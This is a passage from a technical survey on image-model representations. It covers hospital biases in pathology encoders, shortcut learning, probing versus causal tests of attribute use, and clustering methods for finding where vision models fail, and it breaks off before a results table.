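| Encoder | Tumour or normal | Centre | Median margin | Patches with no positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
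| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2 | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L distinguish tumour from normal tissue equally well, but in Hibou-L nearly every patch lies closer to different tissue from its own centre than to the same tissue from elsewhere. An accuracy test on patches from familiar centres would not reveal this. The centre can also be identified from DINOv2's vectors, which confirms that the information is in the pictures. DINOv2 has a higher margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, so specialising in tissue can increase the centre's influence.

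The result also depends on the collection. Seven of the 20 pathology encoders had a negative median margin on Camelyon, compared with one on another collection and none on the third. Even on those other two collections, the least robust tenth of patches had a negative average margin in every encoder.

### Diagnosis and correction

Grouping by hospital becomes dangerous when some hospitals send mostly malignant samples and others mostly healthy ones. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model in the PathoROB work that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the hospital it came from had sent almost only healthy samples.

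Errors of this kind also occur when the collection is less lopsided. De Jong and colleagues took patches whose cancer type a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong and checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They used only the two cancer types with patches from all five centres, so by chance one in five neighbours would come from the patient's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest neighbours did. A trained linear classifier was also wrong more often on patches that the nearest-neighbour method misclassified because of their centre. This suggests that the linear classifier had the same weakness, although some patches may be hard for any method.

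A diagnosis usually concerns a whole slide, so programs combine thousands of patches to predict it. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested whether this averages out the hospital's influence, using six encoders, four datasets and two ways of combining patches. Information about the hospital still affected slide-level predictions when hospital and diagnosis were correlated in the data.

Researchers can try to remove the hospital's signature by recolouring the slides to a common standard or by adjusting the vectors. Kömen and colleagues found that correction and a more robust encoder considerably reduced the risk of errors but didn't eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) notes that in their tests performance still dropped across centres even when recolouring and adjustment were combined. The 2026 slide-level study applied ComBat, a standard method that removes each centre's shift and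 scale and is meant to keep biological differences. A combined score for accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 configurations and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points.

Correcting for differences between hospitals can also remove information about malignancy. Suppose malignancy moves a patch from 0 to 10 along one axis, and 90 per cent of hospital A's patches are malignant but only 10 per cent of hospital B's. The hospital averages are 9 and 1, and subtracting them removes a difference of 8 that came entirely from malignancy.

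| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, hospital A | 10 | 1 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 0 | −9 |
| Malignant, hospital B | 10 | 9 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 0 | −1 |

Malignant patches from hospital A now lie 2 away from hospital B's healthy patches and 8 away from its malignant ones. Neither hospital had a signature of its own in this example, so the correction created the problem. ComBat can allow for known diagnoses, but a new patient's slide has not been diagnosed yet.

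Changing the encoder avoids this problem. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a small add-on with strong augmentations and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, varied the staining and scanning under controlled conditions and found that several unmodified encoders still performed well, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

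### Shortcuts without labels

A classifier can learn a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the label, as chest drains did for collapsed lungs. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) also found shortcuts in several encoders trained without labels, where that reason for learning them is absent. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

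An attribution method called BiLRP divides the similarity between two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. Applied to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, it attributed most of the similarity between two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients to the text printed on both. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's vectors had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases). The negative X-rays came from two sources. The classifier labelled all those from a large public archive correctly, but it labelled 10 of the 25 from a smaller, mixed collection (40 per cent) as positive. The exact rate is uncertain with so few images, but all the COVID-19 cases came from the same mixed collection, so the errors are consistent with the classifier using the source as a shortcut.

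The general-purpose encoders had different shortcuts. CLIP matched garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photograph. When the researchers added a logo to every test image, the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier of eight truck types fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. When they removed the early-layer channels that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with logos returned to 85.0 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the attribution maps, because the researchers changed the model and saw the output change. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching augmented views, were almost unaffected by logos, but with photographs of fish they relied on the people in the picture. On a balanced set of fish photographs that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent and Barlow Twins' from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent.

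Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. Captions often mention names and printed words, so text in an image helps CLIP match it to its caption. Random crops often keep the middle of a photograph, which in pictures of caught fish usually shows a person. These explanations are plausible, but CLIP also learned from a different collection of images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. The augmentation experiment on CLIP-style models separates them for camera and processing traces, because it kept the training images the same.

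### Defect or fact

De Jong and colleagues reject the argument that hospital clusters are not a fault in the encoder. According to that argument, slides from two hospitals really do differ, an encoder trained to capture differences between images should register that, and any harm comes from a later classifier trained on an unbalanced collection. De Jong and colleagues expect the directions for hospital and disease to overlap, partly because hospitals treat different patients. Nobody would then be able to fully remove one afterwards without affecting the other.

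The argument is right about what encoders store. The hospital can be identified from Virchow2's vectors for about 96 per cent of Camelyon patches, yet most of those patches lie closer to the same kind of tissue from other hospitals than to different tissue from the same hospital. An encoder can therefore store the hospital and still arrange patches mainly by biology. But the argument doesn't explain why the same patches are arranged so differently in Hibou-L. How far apart an encoder places two hospitals depends on its training rather than on the slides, so developers can change it.

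Whether a large distance does harm depends on how the vectors are used. A linear classifier trained on balanced data can give little weight to the direction that encodes the hospital. Image search and k-means use the distances as they are. An encoder like Hibou-L is therefore a poor choice for grouping similar tissue, even if a probe can accurately predict the diagnosis from its vectors. The same encoder would be useful for checking whether a collection mixes slides from several laboratories. Ramos and colleagues likewise suspect that CLIP's sensitivity to processing is one reason it helps to detect computer-generated pictures.

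The engineer could photograph the same streets with both cameras at the same time, by day and by night, to find out whether her clusters group images by lighting or by camera.

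## Storing an attribute and using it

Suppose the engineer's double set of photographs shows that her two groups do depend on the lighting. She then knows that the groups exist and are named correctly, but not whether daylight affects the pedestrian score. To find that out, she has to distinguish what a layer stores from what the rest of the network uses.

### Two definitions

Let z be an image's vector in some layer, and let g be the part of the network after that layer. The layer stores an attribute if some predictor can recover the attribute from z for images outside its training set. The network uses the attribute if g(z′) differs from g(z) for some z′ that differs from z only in that attribute.

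Whether a layer stores an attribute depends on which predictors we allow, since a flexible one can succeed where a linear probe fails. How much the model uses the attribute depends on which output and images we consider. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pragmatic view in neuroscience that requires both storage and use. On this view, brain activity represents something only if researchers can reliably decode it from the activity and if changing the activity changes behaviour in the expected way.

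| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | The attribute accounts for much of the difference between vectors | The layer may store it with a smaller spread |
| Probe | The layer stores the attribute | The layer may store it in a form the probe can't read |
| Edit to the vector | Later layers use what the edit changed | They may use the attribute in another form, or on other images |
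| Edit to the image | The output depends on what the edit changed in the picture | Another attribute may have made up for the loss |

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of the second row. It lets a program calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The numbers determine the result, but anyone without the key sees no pattern in them. A failed probe therefore can't prove that a network doesn't use an attribute, although nobody suggests that vision networks work this way.

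### One set of points, three heads

In the four-point pedestrian example, the head ignored the larger coordinate. A similar example with several heads shows why clustering can't detect this. Suppose a layer maps each photograph of a bird to the vector (10b, s), where b is 1 for a water background and −1 for land, and s is 1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's. All four combinations are equally common.

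K-means with two clusters splits the photographs by background, with centres at (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Each point's squared distance from its centre is 1, compared with 100 if the photographs were split by shape. The silhouette score is 0.95 for the split by background and about 0.1 for the split by shape. A linear probe recovers both attributes perfectly, because each is given by the sign of one coordinate.

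| Weights of the head | Score | Change when the background flips | Change when the shape flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | s | 0 | 2 |
| (0.1, 1) | b + s | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 10b | 20 | 0 |

The first head's output depends only on shape, which forms no visible cluster, even though background forms two obvious ones. The second head's output depends equally on shape and background, although background accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. All three heads receive the same points, so analysing the points alone cannot show which head the network has.

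### Which features take up the variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested whether trained networks behave like this, which the invented points don't show. They trained networks to compute several features of each input at once, each with its own output, so that every feature was equally important to the task.

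In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The network was trained to output an easy feature, the value of one entry, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. It got both right on all the test data. But in its penultimate layer, the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, separated by the value of the easy feature alone.

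The researchers then edited the vectors by adding or subtracting multiples of the difference between the typical vector with a feature and the typical vector without it. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other, except when they made very large edits along the hard feature's direction. The hard feature needed smaller edits than the easy one, but more principal components. When the researchers kept only two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four. Simplifying the layer to its main clusters would therefore have discarded one of the two features the network computes.

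t-SNE did somewhat better than principal components when there was only one easy feature. With several, the easy features formed extremely clear clusters and the hard one again became difficult to find.

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The rest arises because a network can compute whether a sum is odd or even through different intermediate steps, which spread the feature's variance over more directions. When the researchers counted all these directions and also taught the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

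Common features also took up more variance than rare ones, which Lampinen and colleagues attribute to common features getting more training. But part of this difference would appear even if the network treated both identically. As in the example with ten attributes, a rare feature adds less variance than a common one that moves the vector just as far.

The results for images are less regular. The researchers trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. In plain convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, colour accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, shape accounted for the most, although they too learned colour first and shape last. When each picture had three objects and some outputs had to compare two of them, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both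 kinds of network, and the differences nearly vanished by the penultimate layer. So there is no reliable rule for correcting a cluster analysis, such as assuming that the network uses complex features more than the clusters suggest.

A linear probe can read a feature stored in a layer even when the network has not learned to use it. In the experiment with zeros and ones, a probe could read the easy feature from the penultimate layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy before the network was trained.

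### Retraining only the last layer

An experiment on real photographs, using the Waterbirds dataset, closely parallels the table of three heads. The dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, about 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land, and only 240 of the 4,795 pictures break the pattern. Researchers judge a classifier by its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handles worst.

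In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of this collection and tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures of birds on a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
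| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the last row is a control. It never saw water or land in training, so it can't have learned to use them as clues, yet it did about as badly on ordinary backgrounds as the network in the second row. Low accuracy on unusual pictures therefore doesn't by itself prove that a classifier has learned a shortcut. The third row is much stronger evidence of one, because its accuracy of 38.4 per cent is far below the accuracy that resulted from an unfamiliar background. Even that network recognised birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed.

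The researchers next replaced the classifier's last layer and kept the rest unchanged. They trained the new layer on the vectors of a small, separate set of pictures with equal numbers from all four groups, a procedure they call deep feature reweighting. In their main comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. On a task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people were men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

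This procedure does not change any photograph's vector, so any clustering of the penultimate layer is the same for both classifiers, although one depends far more on the background than the other. The original head resembled the second row of the three-head table more than the third. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its class scores were roughly the sum of a background score and a bird score, and it classified birds well on grey backgrounds without retraining.

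The ResNet-50 had already been trained on ImageNet, so it may already have learned features of birds. The researchers also tested networks without this pretraining, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image below. When the digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every image in their worst group. A new linear classifier could still identify the lower image accurately from the last convolutional layer if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit didn't match the label in a few training images, the classifier could identify cars and trucks too. So a network can fail to store a useful attribute, but in these tests that happened only when the digit predicted the label perfectly and was much easier to learn than the lower image.

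Two replications agree on the accuracy gains. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with methods designed to protect the worst group. They used two text tasks and four image tasks, including the chest X-rays in which clustering had revealed the drains. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8 per cent and group DRO, the best-known protective method, scored 90.6. With new last layers, they scored 91.1 and 90.0. On all six tasks, the protective methods gained at most one or two points over ordinary training after this replacement. The protective methods had mainly changed how the head weighted the features, not how well the encoder stored them.

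In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the gain on Waterbirds, from 72.9 to 92.6 per cent, and then tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the collection had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did.

| Lesion | Original last layer | New last layer |
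|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new layer gave zero weight to 96 per cent of the units on average, including some that responded only to patches. But some units that it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues conclude from maps of where units are active that the classifier still partly depends on patches, though they acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. The researchers also had to paste patches into the pictures of malignant lesions, for both retraining and testing, because none of those pictures came with one. If a pasted patch looks different from a real one, the new layer could have learned that pasted patches mean cancer, which would help to explain the 98.6 per cent accuracy.

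### Where separation does track use

A good objection to the three-heads example is that training would not leave the points at (10b, s). If the network's task is to name the bird, background varies within each class, and neural collapse shrinks that variation. The points would move towards (0, s), where they can only be split by shape. The head's weights would also line up with the class means. So in the penultimate layer of a classifier trained long after it gets every training image right, the head uses the largest separation between those images.

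This reply is correct, but it applies to few of the clusters that people study. Later layers can still discard the largest difference in an earlier layer. New images don't collapse the way training images do, so differences that the head doesn't use can again be the largest. The reply also doesn't apply to small groups within a class, such as the airplanes and dogs that stayed apart in a network trained to give them one label.

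Even where the reply applies, the direction the head uses may be mislabelled. Suppose a layer stores background and bird as (2b, s), where b is 1 for water and −1 for land, and s is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The two agree in 95 per cent of the training pictures, with equal numbers of each bird. The mean vector is then (1.8, 1) for waterbirds and (−1.8, −1) for landbirds. A head aligned with these means gives the score 1.8 × 2b + s = 3.6b + s, which has the wrong sign for every waterbird on land. The clusters match the bird labels in 95 per cent of the pictures, and the head uses the direction between them, but that direction mostly encodes background.

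An encoder such as DINOv2 comes without a classifier, so it doesn't use any attribute to classify images until someone attaches one. Its clusters may still help predict what that classifier will do. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' vectors, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, which had the larger variance. In the balanced Waterbirds data used for retraining, the background no longer predicted the label, so using it would have done little to help the new head classify the birds.

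### Removing a direction

The most direct test of use is to edit the attribute in the vector and run the rest of the network. Doumanoglou and colleagues call a direction interpretable if it corresponds to a concept that people recognise, and influential if the network consistently uses that concept in its predictions. To remove an attribute without disturbing the others, we need both its decoding direction w, which reads it, and its encoding direction v, along which it moves the points. If we scale them so that w · v = 1, the edited vector is

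z′ = z − (w · z)v

In the earlier example with two attributes of strength a and b, the vector was (a + b, b). The filter w = (1, −1) extracts a, whose encoding direction is v = (1, 0). The edit subtracts av from the vector, which gives (b, b) and leaves b intact. If the head uses only the second coordinate, its score is b before and after the edit, and we correctly conclude that the head doesn't use a.

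Now suppose an analyst has only the filter, perhaps from a probe, and removes the vector's component along it. The result is (a/2 + b, a/2 + b), and the score changes from b to a/2 + b. The edit makes the score depend on a, which it didn't before. According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, many published methods use decoding directions for tasks that require encoding directions.

Any large edit can also change the output because it produces a vector unlike any real image's. A good control is to remove other directions that carry as much variance, as Ding did with the viewing-direction plane. Replacing an attribute with its average value is usually safer than setting it to zero. If the output doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the attribute in a direction that the edit missed.

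### Concept sensitivity

Instead of removing an attribute, an analyst can ask how the score would respond to a little more of it. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in 2018. The analyst collects images with a concept, such as stripes, and images without it, and trains a linear classifier to separate their vectors in one layer. The weights of that classifier form the concept activation vector, v. The sensitivity of the score for class c is its rate of change along that vector,

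S = ∇g_c(z) · v

where ∇g_c(z) lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of z. The concept's score for a class, zebras for instance, is the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

This share ignores the size of the effect. If stripes raise the zebra score by a tiny amount in every image, the concept gets a perfect 1. The vector is also a filter, so it has the problem just described. In the example above, the head that reads only b has a sensitivity of −1 along the filter (1, −1), which wrongly suggests that increasing a lowers the score. Along the encoding direction (1, 0), the sensitivity is correctly 0.

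A newer version, the pattern concept activation vector, subtracts the mean vector of the images without the concept from the mean vector of the images with it. The difference estimates the encoding direction, but it also includes everything else that differs between the two sets. For the layer that stored (2b, s), the difference between waterbirds and landbirds is (3.6, 2), which again is mostly background. The test needs example images in which the concept varies independently of everything else, which ordinary photographs rarely provide.

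### Changing the scene itself

With computer graphics, researchers can produce such images to order. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, collected 2,618 realistic 3D models of objects, called meshes, from 560 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their program renders each object under any combination of nine factors:

- the hue and saturation of the background;
- the camera's direction around the object, its elevation, its distance and its roll (how far it tilts sideways);
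- the lamp's direction, elevation and power.

To make sure that each object was recognisable, they searched for at least one combination in which a standard classifier named it correctly. For all but five of the meshes, at least one of three reference networks succeeded. Most of these five were long, thin objects, such as a bullet train, and moving the camera closer solved the problem.

The main experiment used 100 of the classes and 20 networks trained on ImageNet labels, of which 15 were convolutional and five were transformers. The researchers rendered 5,000 pictures of each mesh, spreading the combinations evenly over the ranges of all nine factors. For each picture and network, they computed the margin

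y = z_c − max z_i

where z_c is the network's score for the correct class and the maximum runs over all the other classes. A positive margin means that the network is right. For every pair of network and mesh, they then fitted a linear regression of the margin on the nine factors, after rescaling everything to the same spread. Because the factors varied independently, each coefficient is close to the plain correlation between that factor and the margin.

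Camera distance had the largest coefficient on average, and moving the camera away lowered the margin. Roll, background saturation and elevation also had considerable effects, and the three lighting factors had smaller ones. A second regression added squares and products of the factors to capture nonlinear effects. For example, if the margin is 0 from far below, 3 from the front and 0 from far above, the linear coefficient for elevation is zero even though elevation determines whether the network is right. In this regression, elevation had a strong effect of this kind, with the worst results at very low and very high angles. Distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors in every network, regardless of its accuracy on ImageNet.

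These rankings depend partly on how widely each attribute was varied. The camera's distance ranged from 1 to 8 units, so the object covered roughly 64 times as much of the picture at the nearest distance as at the farthest. A narrower range would have given distance a smaller coefficient. Galella and colleagues suggest that the networks fail at distances and elevations that are rare in ImageNet, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how common those views are.

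The coefficients also distinguish networks that are similar by other measures. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet both classify 69.8 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, but differ markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and the lamp's power. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, was more like the transformers than older convolutional networks were.

MAPS measures what affects the output, not which layer stores each factor. The researchers also looked at internal vectors as they varied the scene, and found that the points in the intermediate layers of several networks formed the surface of a doughnut. We would expect this shape from two independent circular factors, such as the camera's direction and the background's hue. The surface has no gaps, so a factor can affect the output without producing any clusters. Splitting the variance of these vectors among the nine factors, as Aubry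 and Russell did with theirs, would show how closely the variance due to each factor follows its effect on the margin.

### The dispute over texture

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People usually named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4 per cent. The standard network therefore stored more about shape than its last layer used, but this explains only part of the gap between the two networks.

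Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture often filled the background as well as the object, and it included colours and pieces of outline. People taking the test answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each.

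The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

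Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But by their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so we can't compare the columns directly. Comparing rows is safer. When texture was reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost 20 per cent of its accuracy, while people lost 2 per cent. The network seems to need texture more than people do, though much less than the 2019 result suggested.

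The two tests also measure different things. Suppose a network's score is 3t + 2s, where texture t and shape s are each 1 or −1 and normally agree. When they conflict, the network always follows texture. But it normally doesn't need texture, because the score without it is 2s, which still gives the right answer. The answer is also right if we remove only shape. The network uses both attributes under the definition above, because removing either one changes the score. A test that records only right and wrong answers would miss this, but the MAPS margin would detect it.

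The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the large difference between them must come from training. Modern training often cuts or covers parts of the pictures, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may make a network better at handling shuffled pieces in particular. Training might also explain why ConvNeXt resembles the transformers in the MAPS result. Galella and colleagues attribute the resemblance to ConvNeXt's architecture, but newer architectures usually come with newer training methods.

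What a network uses also depends on its task. Burgert and colleagues trained the basic ResNet-50 on several collections of medical images and several of aerial and satellite images. Removing colour did the most distinctive damage on the medical images, except for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Reducing texture did the most distinctive damage on the aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing estates differ more in surface pattern than in outline.

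## Finding a model's faults by clustering

Developers often cluster images to find out where a model fails. A pedestrian detector that misses 5 per cent of pedestrians may miss them roughly at random, or it may miss half of those who cross the road at dusk. The dusk photographs would then be an error slice, a group of images that share an attribute and on which the model does worse than average. Claims about error slices are easier to check than claims about what a network has learned, since anyone can collect more dusk photographs and count the mistakes.

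### Clustering the vectors alone

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found their cluster of X-rays with chest drains without using information about the network's mistakes. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Domino* that models that rely on drains often miss a collapsed lung when there is no drain, and a missed case could be life-threatening. Hospital records may not mention drains, so developers may be unable to look up a model's accuracy on X-rays with and without drains.

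An average can hide the problem. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 800 of them with a drain, and the model detects 95 per cent of the cases with a drain and 50 per cent of the rest. Its overall detection rate is 86 per cent, which looks good. If k-means separates the two kinds of X-ray, counting the mistakes in each cluster shows that the model misses half of the cases without a drain.

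This only works if the drain accounts for much of the difference between the vectors. That may well be true when a model relies on drains, but it isn't for other faults. For example, a model can do badly on a rare kind of image because it never learned to tell that kind from the others, and its vectors will then mix that kind with the others. In the BREEDS experiments, clusters recovered hidden subclasses poorly even though the subclasses were equally common.

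### Adding the model's mistakes

Later methods let the mistakes influence the grouping. Domino first computes a CLIP vector for each image in a labelled validation set. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping groups and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each group. The program looks for the groups that maximise

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

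where Sⱼ is group j, zᵢ is the CLIP vector of image i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the audited model's prediction. P(Sⱼ) is the group's share of the images, and P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) describes a Gaussian cloud in CLIP's latent space. The last two factors favour groups whose images share a label and a prediction, such as photographs of birds in which the model sees no bird. The exponent γ sets how much these two factors count.

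Suppose the model misclassifies an image that lies between two groups, A and B, which have the same size and the same labels. The image's vector fits A four times as well as B, but this kind of mistake makes up 10 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B. With γ = 0, the image belongs to A with a probability of 0.8. With γ = 1, the odds are 4 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.8, so B becomes the likelier group, with a probability of 0.67. The default of γ = 10 multiplies the odds in favour of B by 8¹⁰, or about a billion. The vector's fit can outweigh even this factor, because Domino uses 128 coordinates. If each coordinate fits A just 1.2 times as well as B, together they favour A by a factor of about 14 billion.

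Finally, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the group's CLIP vectors, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the best match from a list of thousands of phrases.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, present a simpler method called PlaneSpot:

1. Take the images of one class. For each, record the audited model's penultimate-layer vector and its confidence in that class.
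2. Reduce the vectors to two dimensions with scvis, a relative of t-SNE, and rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1.
3. Add the confidence, multiplied by a chosen weight, as a third coordinate.
4. Fit a mixture of Gaussian clouds, using a criterion that penalises extra clouds to choose their number.
5. Rank the clouds by their error rate times their number of errors.

The ranking favours large groups. A group of 100 images with 30 errors scores 0.3 × 30 = 9, while a group of ten images with nine errors scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Clusters on a two-dimensional map may not exist in the full latent space, but this matters less in an audit than elsewhere, because a group with no gap around it can still contain an unusual number of mistakes.

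Plumb and colleagues built models with known faults to measure how often such methods succeed. They generated drawings of simple shapes and trained networks to detect squares, but mislabelled every training drawing that had a chosen combination of features. The networks then failed on nearly all test drawings with that combination and classified 99 per cent of the others correctly. The researchers did the same with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, by mislabelling groups such as zebras or elephants with people.

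A fault counted as found if the method returned groups that consisted mostly of images with the fault and together covered most of those images. "Most" meant 80 per cent for the drawings and 50 per cent for the photographs. A returned group that didn't belong to any fault counted as a false alarm.

| Method | Source of the vectors | Faults found, drawings | False alarms, drawings | Faults found, photographs |
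|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | A separate network trained to resist small malicious changes | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | The audited model | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | The audited model | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even by the easier standard, the best method missed about half of the faults in the photographs. All the methods found a smaller share of the faults when a model had several, often because they merged two faults into one group. Most also did worse on narrowly defined faults. A developer who doesn't know the faults also can't tell which settings she needs. For example, two settings of Spotlight did equally well on average but differed markedly on narrow and broad faults. Faults that arise naturally may be easier or harder to find than those created by mislabelling.

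### The network behind the vectors

Domino's vectors come from CLIP, and the audited model contributes only its predictions. A Domino group such as "birds without sky" can therefore show where the model fails, but it is not evidence that the model separates those images from others or stores anything about the sky. PlaneSpot's groups do reflect the audited model's latent space, though only after heavy compression.

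Vectors from another network can nevertheless be better for finding faults. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases with known faults, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The faults were of three kinds:

- a rare kind of image, with few training examples;
- a correlation that the model may use as a shortcut;
- a kind of image with many wrong labels.

The researchers scored each method by counting how many of the ten images most typical of a group had the known fault. On photographs, with models they had actually trained, CLIP's vectors beat the audited model's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points. BiT, an encoder trained without captions, did as well as CLIP in this test. The advantage probably came from using a good general encoder, whether or not it was trained with captions.

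The advantage was much smaller for correlations, the faults most closely related to what a model uses. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a model that relies on a clue will probably store it, so its own activations can separate the images by that clue. On correlations in photographs, Domino's mixture model also did worse than sorting the images by label and prediction. This makes sense because if a model detects birds by the sky, most of its false alarms will be pictures of sky without birds, so listing the false alarms is enough to reveal the fault.

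Across all the test cases, Domino identified 36 per cent of the faults, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it chose was the name of the fault or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of fault. Domino can miss a fault if CLIP hardly distinguishes the affected images from others, because those images may not form a group in CLIP's latent space.

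### What users conclude from the groups

Finding a group is useful only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model was an object detector trained on COCO photographs, and its faults had arisen naturally.

The researchers chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they formed four groups of photographs with Domino, four with PlaneSpot and four by picking the model's mistakes at random. They showed 20 photographs from each of the 60 groups to three participants, who described what kind of photograph the model failed on. This produced 180 hypotheses, such as that the model fails on photographs of broccoli on pizza.

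To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually fitted it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs that best matched a general description of the object. They found at least 15 fitting photographs, the minimum for a test, for 136 of the 180 hypotheses, although the counts in an appendix add up to 138.

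The table shows the share of correct hypotheses in this main test and two variations. The first variation compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy on all photographs of the object. The second makes the same comparison but also changes the search to favour photographs that match the description better than they match the object's name alone.

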